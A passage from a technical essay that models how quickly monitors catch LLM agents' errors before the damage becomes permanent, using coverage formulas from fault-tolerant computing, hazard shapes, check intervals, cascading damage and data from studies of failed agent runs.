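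For affected models, catching an error can lower the rate of later errors, if the repair also removes the mistake from the history the model reads. The whole-run formula leaves out this benefit. The software agents mentioned earlier may benefit in the same way, since their next step was wrong far more often after a wrong step than after a correct one.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also found a decline in 10,664 runs of nine mostly small or older models on synthetic tasks. Accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. This is weaker evidence of a rising λ than it seems, because the agents rarely recovered after an error, so a single early error can make many later steps wrong without any new error. Mittal also found that a constant chance of success per step fit the decline in task success better than two alternatives in 28 of 36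 combinations of model and task.

Whether detection comes first can differ between kinds of error in the same run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, process a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model had to advance a counter, handle the current record and recognise any record it had seen before.

| Part of the task | Errors over the 400 steps |
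|---|---|
| Counter | None in 8,000 steps across 20 runs |
| Handling the current record | Between 0.0037 and 0.0049 per step, with no clear trend |
| Recognising repeats | 0.0019 per step before step 200, 0.011 after it |

Part of the late rise came from the design, since repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier can only occur late in a run. For repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model did no worse in the second half. But it began to report new records as old ones, making 39 of these false alarms after step 200 and only one before. The previously error-free counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step.

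An operator who measures only one overall λ and one overall C would miss a change in the mix of errors during a run. If errors that the monitor rarely catches become more common late in a run, the average C from short runs will be too high for long ones. It is safer to measure λ and C separately for each kind of error, over runs as long as the intended ones, and add up λ(1 − C) across the kinds.

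### Coverage in fault-tolerant computers

Bobbio's *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (1990) traces the idea of coverage to work at IBM on computers with spare modules. Bouricius and colleagues defined coverage as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage, and used a single number for it in their models. Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, also uses fixed values for an aircraft's control computers: 0.992 when four units vote, 0.99 when three do, 0.89 when two compare results, and 0.75 when one monitors itself. For n units that each fail at rate λ, the probability of losing the system during a flight of length T is roughly nλT(1 − c), where c is the coverage of the initial failure. This is the whole-run formula when the risk is tiny. It also helps explain why Wu found three units slightly more reliable than four, since the fourth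 adds more uncovered failures than the better voting removes.

Treating coverage as a fixed number ignores the time that recovery takes. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, calculated coverage from models of the recovery process, including events that can interrupt it at fixed or random times. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Embedded Digital System Reliability and Safety Analyses* describes one of their models, which includes both a limit on recovery time and the possibility of a second fault during recovery. Geist, in *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling*, writes coverage as the probability that recovery finishes before the next fault. If the rates are constant, this probability is δ/(γ + δ), where δ is the recovery rate and γ is the rate of interfering faults. This is the formula for an agent's error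 with γ in place of μ.

The mathematics applies to agents, and so does a warning from Dugan and Trivedi. They found that trying to recover from a possibly temporary error, instead of removing the affected component, can make a system less reliable unless detection is nearly perfect. The error may still be there after the attempt and escape detection the next time. Telling an agent to try again after its monitor flags an error, with the same history and monitor, carries a similar risk. Restoring a clean snapshot would be closer to removing the component.

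In one of Geist's examples, recovery takes half a second on average and an interfering fault arrives about once in 8,000 hours, so the fault comes first in about two of every 100 million recoveries. Engineers can then treat coverage as instantaneous with little loss of accuracy. *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* shows that this shortcut errs on the safe side, as it did in the slow race above, where it gave 0.51 instead of 0.63. The extreme difference in speed does not carry over to agents, for which detection and harm may both take only a few steps. Small changes in either time can therefore change C substantially.

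The source of the harm differs too. In Geist's model, a separate fault interrupts the recovery, and it occurs at the same rate whatever the first fault was. But an agent's error usually causes damage through the agent's own next actions, which depend on the error and on whether the agent has noticed it. A value of μ measured on one kind of error may therefore be badly wrong for another.

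## How the shapes of the two hazards change the answer

Two monitors can both take ten steps on average to flag an error and still catch very different shares of errors before the damage is permanent. One might take ten steps every time, while the other flags half of its errors immediately and the rest after twenty steps. The formula δ/(δ + μ) gives the same value for both, because it assumes constant hazards and uses only the average times to detection and to permanent damage. C also depends on how those times are spread around their averages.

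### Spread in detection times

Suppose harm arrives at a constant rate μ. If a monitor flags an error after t steps, the damage is still repairable at that moment with probability e^(−μt). Effective coverage is the average of this probability over all detection times:

C = average of e^(−μT_d)

Geist derives the same expression for computers, with recovery time in place of T_d, and it holds for any distribution of recovery time. The expression also covers errors that the monitor never flags. Their T_d is infinite, so they add nothing to the average.

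With μ at 0.1 per step and an average detection time of 10 steps, C is

- 0.37 if detection always takes exactly 10 steps (e^(−1)),
- 0.50 if detection has a constant hazard (0.1/0.2),
- 0.57 if the monitor flags half of the errors at once and half at step 20 ((1 + e^(−2))/2).

The differences arise because e^(−μt) drops steeply at first and then flattens. Moving one detection from step 10 to step 0 raises its chance of being in time from 0.37 to 1, a gain of 0.63. Delaying another from step 10 to step 20 lowers its chance from 0.37 to 0.14, a loss of 0.23. The average detection time stays the same, but C rises.

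This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends upwards, as this one does, the average of the curve's values is never lower than its value at the average. So any detector that takes 10 steps on average has a C of at least 0.37 against this harm rate, and its C can be close to 1. For example, a detector that flags 90% of errors at once and the other 10% at step 100 also averages 10 steps, but its C is 0.90.

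This detector has a high C, but nearly all of the errors in the slow tenth cause damage before it flags them. If those are the serious errors, an operator may prefer the detector with the lower C.

### Spread in harm times

Now suppose that detection has a constant rate δ and the time to harm varies. If the damage becomes permanent after t steps, the detector has flagged the error by then with probability 1 − e^(−δt), so

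C = 1 − average of e^(−δT_h)

This curve bends the other way, and spread now lowers C. The table applies the same three patterns to each of the two times in turn, while the other has a constant hazard of 0.1 per step.

| Pattern of times, averaging 10 steps | C if detection times follow it | C if harm times follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Constant hazard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half at once, half at step 20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

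When half the errors cause harm immediately, the detector can't catch those errors in time. The extra ten steps it gets on the others don't make up for this, because it would already have flagged most of them by step 10.

For a given average, the best case is therefore the one in which harm always takes exactly that long.

### When the average is enough, and when the rule reverses

The spread of detection times has a noticeable effect only when detection and harm take similar lengths of time. If harm is a hundred times rarer, with μ at 0.001, the three patterns of detection give a C of 0.9900, 0.9901 and 0.9901. Over such short waits the curve is almost a straight line, so C depends almost entirely on the average wait.

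This helps explain a result from older computers. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, criticised earlier work for estimating only the share of faults that a system would eventually cover, since dependability also depends heavily on how long this takes. But they found that the exact shape of the delay distribution made little difference in practical systems that eventually cover nearly every fault, so they could model the delay with a constant hazard. That simplification is unsafe for an agent whose errors do permanent damage within a few steps.

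The rule that detectors benefit from spread in their detection times also requires a constant or falling hazard of harm. Against a fixed deadline, spread helps a detector that is usually too late and hurts one that is usually in time. If the damage always comes at step 15, a detector that always takes 10 steps catches every error, while the one that flags half at once and half at step 20 catches only half. If the damage always comes at step 8, the first detector catches none and the second still catches half.

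### Hazards that fall or rise

Engineers often describe waiting times with the Weibull distribution, in which a single number, the shape k, sets the direction of the hazard. For detection, the survival function and the hazard are

S_d(t) = e^(−(δt)^k)

h_d(t) = kδ^k t^(k−1)

The hazard of detection falls over time if k is below 1, is constant at δ if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. The hazard of harm has the same form, with μ in place of δ.

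If both hazards have the same k, their ratio is the same at every moment, because the factor kt^(k−1) cancels. Whenever a race ends, the chance that detection ended it is therefore

C = δ^k / (δ^k + μ^k)

*Stress-strength reliability of Weibull distribution based on progressively censored samples* (Asgharzadeh, Valiollahi and Raqab, 2011) gives an equivalent formula for comparing the stress on a component with its strength. In one example, a rocket engine fires successfully if the pressure from the burning propellant stays below the strength of the chamber.

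The table shows C when detection is twice as fast as harm, meaning it takes half as long on average. The last column shows how many times faster detection has to be for C to reach 0.90.

| Shape k | Both hazards | C with detection twice as fast | Speed advantage needed for C = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falling | 0.59 | 81 times |
| 1 | Constant | 0.67 | 9 times |
| 2 | Rising | 0.80 | 3 times |
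| 3 | Rising more steeply | 0.89 | 2.1 times |

At k = 3 most times are close to their average, so the faster process usually finishes first. At k = 0.5 times vary so widely that the slower process often finishes first. A high k therefore lowers C for a slow detector as much as it raises C for a fast one. If detection takes twice as long as harm on average, C is 0.41 at k = 0.5 and only 0.11 at k = 3.

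The check described earlier, which compares the endings of short races with those of long ones, also cannot determine the value of k when both hazards share it. Lindqvist notes that when competing hazards rise and fall together, the type of ending is independent of its time. The share of detections would therefore be the same early and late for any common k. Forecasts, however, depend on k. Suppose detection currently comes first in two thirds of cases. Doubling the speed of the detector would raise C to 0.74 if k is 0.5, to 0.80 if k is 1, and to 0.89 if k is 2. The times at which races end can help to distinguish these cases, because under this model they follow a Weibull distribution with the same k.

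Using a value of k from studies of task length would be a mistake. Zhao cites Weibull fits with shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, but these fits describe the failure of whole tasks, and their shapes may only reflect the mix of easy and hard tasks discussed earlier.

### What the shapes look like in an agent's run

A detection hazard falls over time when the evidence of an error is plain at first and then disappears from view. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory with certain access rules. It put "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, in front of its command, and the terminal returned "sudo: not found". The program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the directory somewhere else. The message appeared several times in the first four steps. After that the commands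 worked, and a final check showed that the access rules were all set, though the directory was in the wrong place. A monitor that missed the early messages would have found less and less evidence of the error as the run continued.

The detection hazard rises over time when evidence comes late. In the git run, the screen showed no error until the agent tried to save its work. Mittal warns of an extreme case in which operators monitor only whether whole tasks succeed, so they cannot see that a run is going wrong until it has failed, even if the mistake came at the second step. Patrolling for errors at a steady rate comes closest to producing a constant detection hazard.

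The agent's own checks could add an early peak to the detection hazard, but agents often skip them. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that seven models ran a recognisable check before their next edit after only 7% to 17% of the turns in which they edited a file. When the software reminded the agents after an edit, they ran a check within two turns in 58% to 72% of cases. The two counts use different time windows, and a check can miss the error. Still, operators can apparently use reminders to get much more checking done soon after an edit, when most errors are still easy to repair.

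The hazard of harm can fall, stay roughly constant or rise over time. If an agent posts a wrong announcement in a busy chat channel, most readers see it within minutes. If nobody has read it by the evening, anyone is unlikely to read it in the next minute, so the hazard has fallen. A wrong entry in a database that other programs consult at random times has a roughly constant hazard. If an agent leaves a process running that slowly fills a disk, nothing is lost for hours, and then the hazard rises as the space runs out. Studies of agent runs give only a rough idea of which shape is most common.

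The next table pairs these shapes, with k at 0.5, 1 and 2. Both times average 10 steps in every cell.

| | Harm hazard falling | Harm hazard constant | Harm hazard rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection hazard falling** | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| **Detection hazard constant** | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| **Detection hazard rising** | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

C ranges from 0.28 to 0.72 even though the averages stay the same. Most of the difference comes from the first few steps. The detector with the falling hazard flags 36% of errors within one step, compared with 10% for the constant hazard and less than 1% for the rising one. It has the same average detection time as the others only because a few errors take very long to flag, with about 4% of all errors still unflagged after 50 steps.

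### Harm in the same step as the error

Under a Weibull curve, even the fastest harm takes a little time to develop. But some agent errors do harm immediately, because the wrong action is itself the damage. Examples include deleting the only copy of an experiment, as one agent did, and sending confidential text to the wrong person.

If a share q of errors does irreversible harm in the step where the agent makes them, a detector that works after the action can win only among the rest:

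C = (1 − q) × C_rest

Here C_rest is the effective coverage of the errors that leave some time. C cannot exceed 1 − q, however good the detector is. If q is 0.2, and δ is 0.2 and μ is 0.1 for the remaining errors, then C is 0.8 × 0.667, or 0.53. Making the detector ten times faster raises C to 0.76, still below the limit of 0.80. A check that blocked 90% of the immediately harmful actions would raise C from 0.53 to 0.71 with the original detector.

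Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not remove this ceiling, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can add to the damage. In current frameworks, an agent that resumes from a checkpoint may repeat actions it already carried out, including payments.

The best available estimate of q comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that 60.9% of the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs left at least one step in which recovery was possible. The other 39% left none, so even a perfect detector acting after each step would have been too late. This figure probably overstates q for errors in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. It also covers only the loss of the task, so an operator needs a separate q for damage outside the task.

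### Checks that run only at intervals

Many monitors look at a run every few steps. Their detection hazard is zero between checks and jumps at each one. Suppose a check runs every L steps and finds every error present, while harm arrives at a constant rate μ. If an error is equally likely to occur anywhere between two checks, it waits between 0 and L steps for the next one. Averaging e^(−μt) over these waits gives

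C = (1 − e^(−μL)) / (μL)

With μ at 0.1, C is 0.79 for a check every 5 steps, 0.63 for every 10 and 0.43 for every 20. If each check finds only half of the errors present, C for a check every 10 steps drops from 0.63 to 0.39, because an error that gets past one check has another ten steps to do damage.

Spacing the checks irregularly usually lowers C, even though spread in detection times can raise it. If checks come at random moments, still 10 steps apart on average, more errors fall into the long gaps than into the short ones, so the average wait doubles from 5 steps to 10 and C falls from 0.63 to 0.50. Random timing helps when errors tend to come right after a check, for instance because the agent begins a new part of the task each time it passes one. With regular checks, such errors would wait almost the full 10 steps and C would be about 0.37.

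If damage always comes exactly 8 steps after the error, a perfect check every 10 steps catches 80% of errors in time. A check every 7 steps catches all of them, so checking more often would not catch any more.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied how often a monitor checked an agent on 300 software repair tasks. Without the monitor, the agent, running on GPT-5-mini, had solved 145 tasks and failed 155. The monitor, running on GPT-5.2, read the agent's recent steps at fixed intervals and wrote advice to it. With a check every 3 steps, the agent solved 37 (23.87%) of the tasks it had failed before, compared with 22 (14.19%) with a check every 15. At every interval, it still solved at least 88% of the tasks it had solved before.

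These success rates reflect more than C. Some of the 37 successes may be luck, since an agent that fails a task once can solve it on another attempt. Chance could also account for part of the 15-task difference between the intervals. A monitor that checks every 3 steps gives about five times as much advice as one that checks every 15, so the agent may have gained from the amount of help as well as its timing. The result fits the race model but doesn't show how much of the gain came from speed.

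Their own system, Cadence, changes the interval between checks as the run goes on. When the monitor finds nothing seriously wrong, it waits longer before the next check. When it finds the agent stuck or about to make things worse, it returns to the shortest interval. This suits errors that come in clusters, but the first serious error after a long quiet stretch comes when checks are furthest apart. If that error does its damage quickly, the adaptive schedule leaves more time for the damage to occur before the next check than a fixed short interval would.

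Cadence can also discard a proposed step before the agent carries it out, so the ceiling set by immediate harm doesn't apply to the steps it inspects. If it checks every 5 steps and dangerous actions are equally likely to fall on any step, it would inspect only a fifth of them. With q at 0.2, the ceiling would rise only from 0.80 to 0.84. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, suggests concentrating on the few dangerous stretches, such as deleting files or moving money, that often sit among safe actions in a long plan. A check triggered by those actions would inspect every one it detects, at any step.

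Checking takes work, which pushes operators towards longer intervals between checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent's total work is lowest when the interval is roughly the square root of the ratio of the work per check to the error rate. If a check takes as much work as 4 steps and the agent makes one error per 100 steps, the best interval is about 20 steps. But in that model nothing the agent does is permanent, so there is no μ, and an error only means repeating the steps since the last check. At a harm rate of 0.1 per step, checking every 20 steps would catch just 43% of errors in time.

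### What limits coverage for each pair of shapes

| Detection hazard | Harm hazard | What limits effective coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The share of errors flagged in the first step or two |
| Falling | Constant | The errors missed at first, which then stay unflagged for a long time |
| Falling | Rising | The errors that the detector still misses when the danger begins to climb |
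| Constant | Falling | Harm in the first few steps, before a steady patrol has had many chances |
| Constant | Constant | The ratio of the two rates |
| Constant | Rising | The number of errors the patrol can flag during the safe early period |
| Rising | Falling | The wait for evidence, during which much of the harm happens |
| Rising | Constant | The length of that wait compared with the average time to harm |
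| Rising | Rising | Which hazard climbs sooner, since a small lead decides many races |
| Jumps at regular checks | Constant | The interval between checks, and the share of errors each check misses |
| Jumps at regular checks | Fixed deadline | Whether a check always falls before the deadline |
| Any, if it acts after the step | Immediate for a share q of errors | The ceiling of 1 − q |

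## When damage grows step by step

Effective coverage treats harm as a single event and assumes that an operator can fully correct the error until then, but not at all afterwards. That suits an email that goes to every customer at once. But suppose the agent in the booking run wrote to one customer per step. Its first wrong message would already be permanent, so a monitor that flagged the error twenty messages later would be too late by this measure. The flag would still spare every customer the agent had not yet reached, but C does not count that benefit.

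### The damage function

The *damage function* D(t) is the total damage an error has done t steps after it happened, if nobody has flagged it by then. The unit can be misinformed customers, corrupted files or money. If a flag stops the damage at once but does not reverse any of it, then

expected damage = ∫ D′(t) S_d(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

D′(t) is the rate at which damage grows t steps after the error. S_d(t), the survival function of detection, is the probability that the error is still unflagged at that time. Damage grows only while the error is unflagged, so the formula multiplies the two and integrates the product over time. For example, the patrol described earlier leaves 13% of errors unflagged after nine steps. If an unflagged error would misinform three customers in the tenth step, that step adds about 0.4 customers to the expected damage.

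The formula comes from averaging D(T_d) over all detection times and integrating by parts. *WUSH* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, includes a short proof, which requires that D(t) × S_d(t) approach zero as t grows. If errors differ in how fast they do damage, D(t) can be their average damage by time t, as long as the faster ones are no easier or harder to detect.

### One loss, or the same loss at every step

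For a one-off loss of size L, D jumps from zero to L at T_h, so expected damage is L times the probability that the error is still unflagged at T_h. This is the original race between detection and harm. With a detection rate of 0.2 and a harm rate of 0.1, harm comes first a third of the time, so expected damage is L/3.

If the damage instead grows by a constant amount a per step, D(t) = at and D′(t) is always a. The integral of the survival function is the average time to detection, so

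expected damage = a × average T_d

A monitor that takes five steps on average to detect the error lets through five wrong emails on average. The spread of detection times doesn't affect this average, though it strongly affected C.

In one run from Wang and colleagues, an agent renamed its own account and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Each turn of waiting added to the loss, so a flag after ten turns could have saved the other 71. The renaming was a separate loss that happened in one step and remained after the run.

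### A cascade

Damage can also produce more damage. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a table, other programs copy it into their own tables, and further programs copy it from those. If the number of wrong entries grows at a rate g, there are e^(gt) of them after t steps, and the damage beyond the original entry is

D(t) = e^(gt) − 1

With a constant detection rate δ, expected damage is the integral of ge^(gt) × e^(−δt), which is

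expected damage = g / (δ − g), if δ is greater than g

The table uses g = 0.1, so the number of wrong entries doubles about every seven steps. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the damage stops growing when the run ends.

| Detection rate δ | Average steps to detection | Expected damage with no end | With 20 steps left | With 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
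| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | No finite value | 2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 | No finite value | 3.4 | 295 |
| 0 | Never | No finite value | 6.4 | 22,025 |

Slowing detection from 5 steps to 9.1 raises the expected damage tenfold. When the detection rate δ equals the damage growth rate g, the chance that an error is still unflagged falls as fast as its damage accelerates. Every step then adds the same 0.1 to the expected damage, so the total has no limit. In discrete steps, a patrol with a 20% chance of detection per step keeps expected damage finite only if the damage grows by less than 25% per step.

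A typical error does little damage even when the average is infinite. At δ = 0.1, the monitor still flags half of all errors within seven steps, before the damage exceeds 1. The average is infinite because a few errors go undetected for a long time. The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a similar process, studied by Reed and Hughes, in which things grow exponentially and die at a constant rate, and their sizes at death follow a power law. By the review's formula for shares of wealth, the worst 1% of errors at δ = 0.11 produce about 66% of all the wrong entries. A log of 100 errors has a 37% chance of containing none of that worst 1%, and its average damage would then be about 2.8 instead of 10. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) derives the same kind of tail for growth that varies randomly from step to step.

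Total damage stays finite because the run ends. With N steps left, expected damage is g(1 − e^(−(δ−g)N))/(δ − g), or gN when the two rates are equal. In the table, even a very slow monitor is tolerable with twenty steps left, but not with a hundred. This limit applies only to damage that stops growing when the agent stops. Other programs can keep copying a wrong price after the agent has stopped, until somebody corrects it or there is nowhere left to copy it.

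Cascades also change which detector is best. The four detectors below all take 10 steps on average to detect an error. The table gives their C against a constant harm rate of 0.1, and their expected damage both when it grows by 1 per step and when it grows in a cascade with g = 0.05.

| When the detector flags errors | C | Linear damage | Cascade damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 10 | 0.65 |
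| Constant hazard | 0.50 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Half at once, half at step 20 | 0.57 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 90% at once, 10% at step 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 14.7 |

The last detector has by far the highest C and by far the worst cascade damage. Nearly all of that damage comes from the tenth of errors it leaves undetected for 100 steps.

### What a late flag is worth

Suppose an error happens with 100 steps left in a run. The next table shows how much of the damage a flag prevents.

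| Type of damage | Flag at step 10 | Flag at step 30 | Flag at step 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss at step 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear growth | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Cascade, g = 0.05 | 99.6% | 98% | 40% |

When damage keeps growing, late detection still limits the loss, whereas detection after a one-off harm prevents nothing. The eventual detection probability c therefore matters again, even when the detector is slow. For example, a monitor might flag 90% of errors after five steps on average and never flag the rest. If an error causes one wrong email per step and 100 steps remain, the expected damage is 14.5 emails, of which 10 come from the errors the monitor never flags. A second check that caught those errors at step 50 would halve the 10. If the harm were instead a single event with a constant rate of 0.1 per step, the second check would prevent almost no harm, because only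 0.7% of those errors would still be harmless by step 50.

A cost that grows with delay also affects how much evidence a monitor should wait for. Statisticians study this problem as *quickest detection*, which means spotting a change in a stream of data as early as possible without too many false alarms. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proves that if the cost of a false alarm stays the same, a higher cost of delay makes the best time to raise an alarm earlier. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a penalty introduced by Poor, in which each further step of delay costs β times as much as the one before. This penalty approaches a linear cost as β approaches 1, and with β = e^g it is proportional to the cascade formula above.

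The usual method adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Under Poor's penalty, the best rule also adds log β at every step, so the total climbs even when the latest evidence is neutral. To use these rules exactly, an operator would need to know how the data behave before and after an error, which is hard to specify for an agent's transcript. It is easier to apply the general lesson that more false alarms are worth accepting when damage may be spreading.

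### Do agents' errors multiply?

The cascade formula is useful only if some damage grows exponentially. Rahman and colleagues found that wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps, which may look like evidence of such growth. The table adds their figures for computer use and the ratio they call *stickiness*.

| Type of task | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
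| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |

A wrong step therefore makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This is strong evidence that errors cluster, but not that they grow exponentially. An agent takes one step at a time, so the number of wrong steps can never grow faster than the number of steps.

Judging by the percentages, the effect also seems milder than a cascade. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, a wrong step in software engineering would lead to about 0.6 more wrong steps over the rest of a long run than a correct step would. In computer use, it would lead to about 1.1 more. The effect would fade within a few steps, and wrong steps would settle at about 5% of all steps in software engineering and 11% in computer use. The effect probably lasts longer in real runs, since an agent can follow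 a wrong plan for fifty steps.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which errors do compound. Each error permanently raises the chance of the next, so the error rate is multiplied by 1 + c at every step, where c here is the strength of that effect. If the error rate starts at 3% and c is 0.1, the rate would pass 100% by step 38, so the growth must stop before then. The paper offers the model only as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

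There is also evidence that an error's influence can fade. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in 144 conversations with two small language models that had a long-term memory, and compared these conversations with matched ones without the error. The error's influence generally declined as the conversation went on. It lasted longer when the error entered through the memory than through the user's next question, and it sometimes remained in the memory after it disappeared from the model's ordinary answers. The study covered only conversations, so it doesn't show how fast damage grows when an agent can change files or send messages.

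Exponential growth is more plausible where one error reaches many readers, each of which passes it on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how a single false claim spreads among agents that reuse one another's messages, until the group reaches a "false consensus". Growth still has to slow once most agents have adopted the claim. The damage from a few wrong steps can also accelerate if each step does more harm than the last, but a count of wrong steps would not show this.

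### Hard tasks also produce runs of errors

Clustering also does not establish that one error causes the next. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks of equal length, an agent gets 2% of steps wrong in 95 tasks and 60% wrong in the 5 hardest. Within each task, errors are independent, so no error makes another more likely. When the steps from all tasks are pooled, an error follows 37.5% of wrong steps and 3.2% of correct ones. The ratio is almost 12, close to what Rahman and colleagues found.

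They also had language models classify each mistake as a fresh fault or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This fits the idea that errors cause later errors, but the labels depend on how a judge reads the transcript, and two judges agreed only moderately well on the distinction (a kappa of 0.64). *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, uses a stricter rule, under which a mistake counts as a consequence only if the later task uses the earlier wrong result and correcting that result would probably make the task come out right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that labelling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it.

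Comparing steps within the same run removes part of the problem, because a hard task then can't be mistaken for the effect of an earlier error. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) did this for 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, counting a call as off-path if most successful runs of the task did not use that tool. An off-path call raised the chance that the next was off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. The chance therefore slightly more than doubled, a much smaller increase than 11 to 14 times. The two measures are not directly comparable, though, because an off-path call is often not an error. A difficult stretch within a run could still produce several off-path calls in a row.

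Experiments that change the history give better evidence of causation. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the history of a running-sum task, models' later accuracy fell, including that of larger models. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous sum correctly, even if that sum was wrong, so an inherited wrong total cannot explain the drop.

Damage to the files an agent works on can matter even if the model ignores its own past mistakes, as the models that reasoned before answering did in that experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which coding agents repaired a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct copy, and 36.5% when they inherited the files as earlier repairs had left them. That is good evidence that damage carries over from one task to the next. To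 find out whether it also accelerates, an experimenter would have to measure the gap after each successive inherited repair and check whether it grows by more each time.

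## What studies of agent runs show about the two times

The rates in most of the examples so far were invented. Researchers have to go through recorded runs step by step to find out how long agents' errors stay repairable and how soon anyone notices them. Zhao and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues did this for thousands of runs in 2026. Many of the errors they studied made failure unavoidable within a few steps, and warnings often came after that point or changed nothing.

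### Three marked steps in each failed run

Zhao and colleagues studied runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out practical tasks through a command line and automated tests check the final state of the computer. They combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three *scaffolds*, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the output. This gave them 1,794 usable runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed.

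In each failed run, annotators marked three steps. The *decisive error* is the one that determined the failure, which isn't always the first error. The annotators identified it in hindsight and did not test whether correcting it would have made the run succeed. *Lock-in* is the point after which they saw no successful recovery. The *first visible sign* is the earliest output that revealed a problem, such as git's error message in the run with the wrong directory, and it can come before or after lock-in. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full run. They agreed almost perfectly on the three steps, though starting from the same draft probably increased their agreement.

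The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Half of the failed runs lasted 27 steps or more.

The median window between error and lock-in was only one step, although subtracting 7 from 12 suggests that a detector has five steps to catch a typical error. Five made-up runs show how both figures can be right.

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
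|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 3 | 1 step |
| B | Step 4 | Step 12 | 8 steps |
| C | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| D | Step 13 | Step 14 | 1 step |
| E | Step 15 | Step 30 | 15 steps |
| **Median** | **Step 7** | **Step 12** | **1 step** |

The median error time comes from run C and the median lock-in time from run B, so the difference between them is not the window in either run. Subtracting the average times does give the average window, which is 5.2 steps here. Long windows in runs B and E raise that average, and a detector that needed five steps would still be too late in three of the five runs.

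Zhao and colleagues write that visible signs appear about ten steps after the decisive error, but this figure also comes from comparing medians. It leaves out runs without any visible sign, and about 28% of failed runs never received an observable error signal. The first visible sign can come before or after T_d, because an agent can overlook an error message for many steps, and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can find a mistake before any output reveals it.

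### How quickly errors became unrecoverable

Zhao and colleagues also report that 60.9% of decisive errors left at least one step before lock-in, 43.9% left at least three, and 239 of the 1,184 (20.2%) left more than ten. These are three points on the survival function of T_h, and the average hazard between them can be calculated from the share of errors that lock in between one point and the next.

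| Steps after the error | Runs that locked in | Runs still recoverable afterwards | Average hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same step) | 463 | 721 (60.9%) | 39% |
| 1 to 2 | 201 | 520 (43.9%) | 15% |
| 3 to 10 | 281 | 239 (20.2%) | 9% |
| More than 10 | 239 | – | Unknown |

The hazard of losing the task is highest at the step where the error occurs and then falls. As with the mix of easy and hard tasks discussed earlier, the fall may only reflect a mix of errors that lose the task quickly and errors that lose it slowly, so it doesn't show that any particular error becomes safer with age.

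Based on the median window, at least half of the errors locked in within one step. This narrows the estimated share still recoverable after that step to between 44% and 50%. A detector that flagged every error exactly one step late would therefore catch no more than half of them in time.

The patrol described earlier, which has a 20% chance of flagging an error at each step, would do worse. Its effective coverage C against this curve is about 0.35 if losses are spread smoothly between the known points. Doubling the chance of flagging an error to 40% per step would raise C only to about 0.42, because so many losses come before the patrol's first or second check.

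These figures probably understate an outside monitor's chance of catching an error in time. Lock-in marks the point after which the agent only extended its error, even if someone else could still have corrected it, so the measured window depends partly on the agent's tendency to persist in its errors. Shen and colleagues restarted runs instead and measured their windows from the largest drop in the chance of success, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

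The sample also leaves out errors that agents corrected on the way to success, which tends to make the window look shorter. The models date from 2025, and the 21 combinations of model and scaffold solved between 19% and 45% of their tasks, whereas Rahman and colleagues list a success rate of 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Stronger models make fewer of these errors, but it's hard to guess how the windows have changed, because the remaining errors could be subtler and slower to do damage, or they could be impossible to repair.

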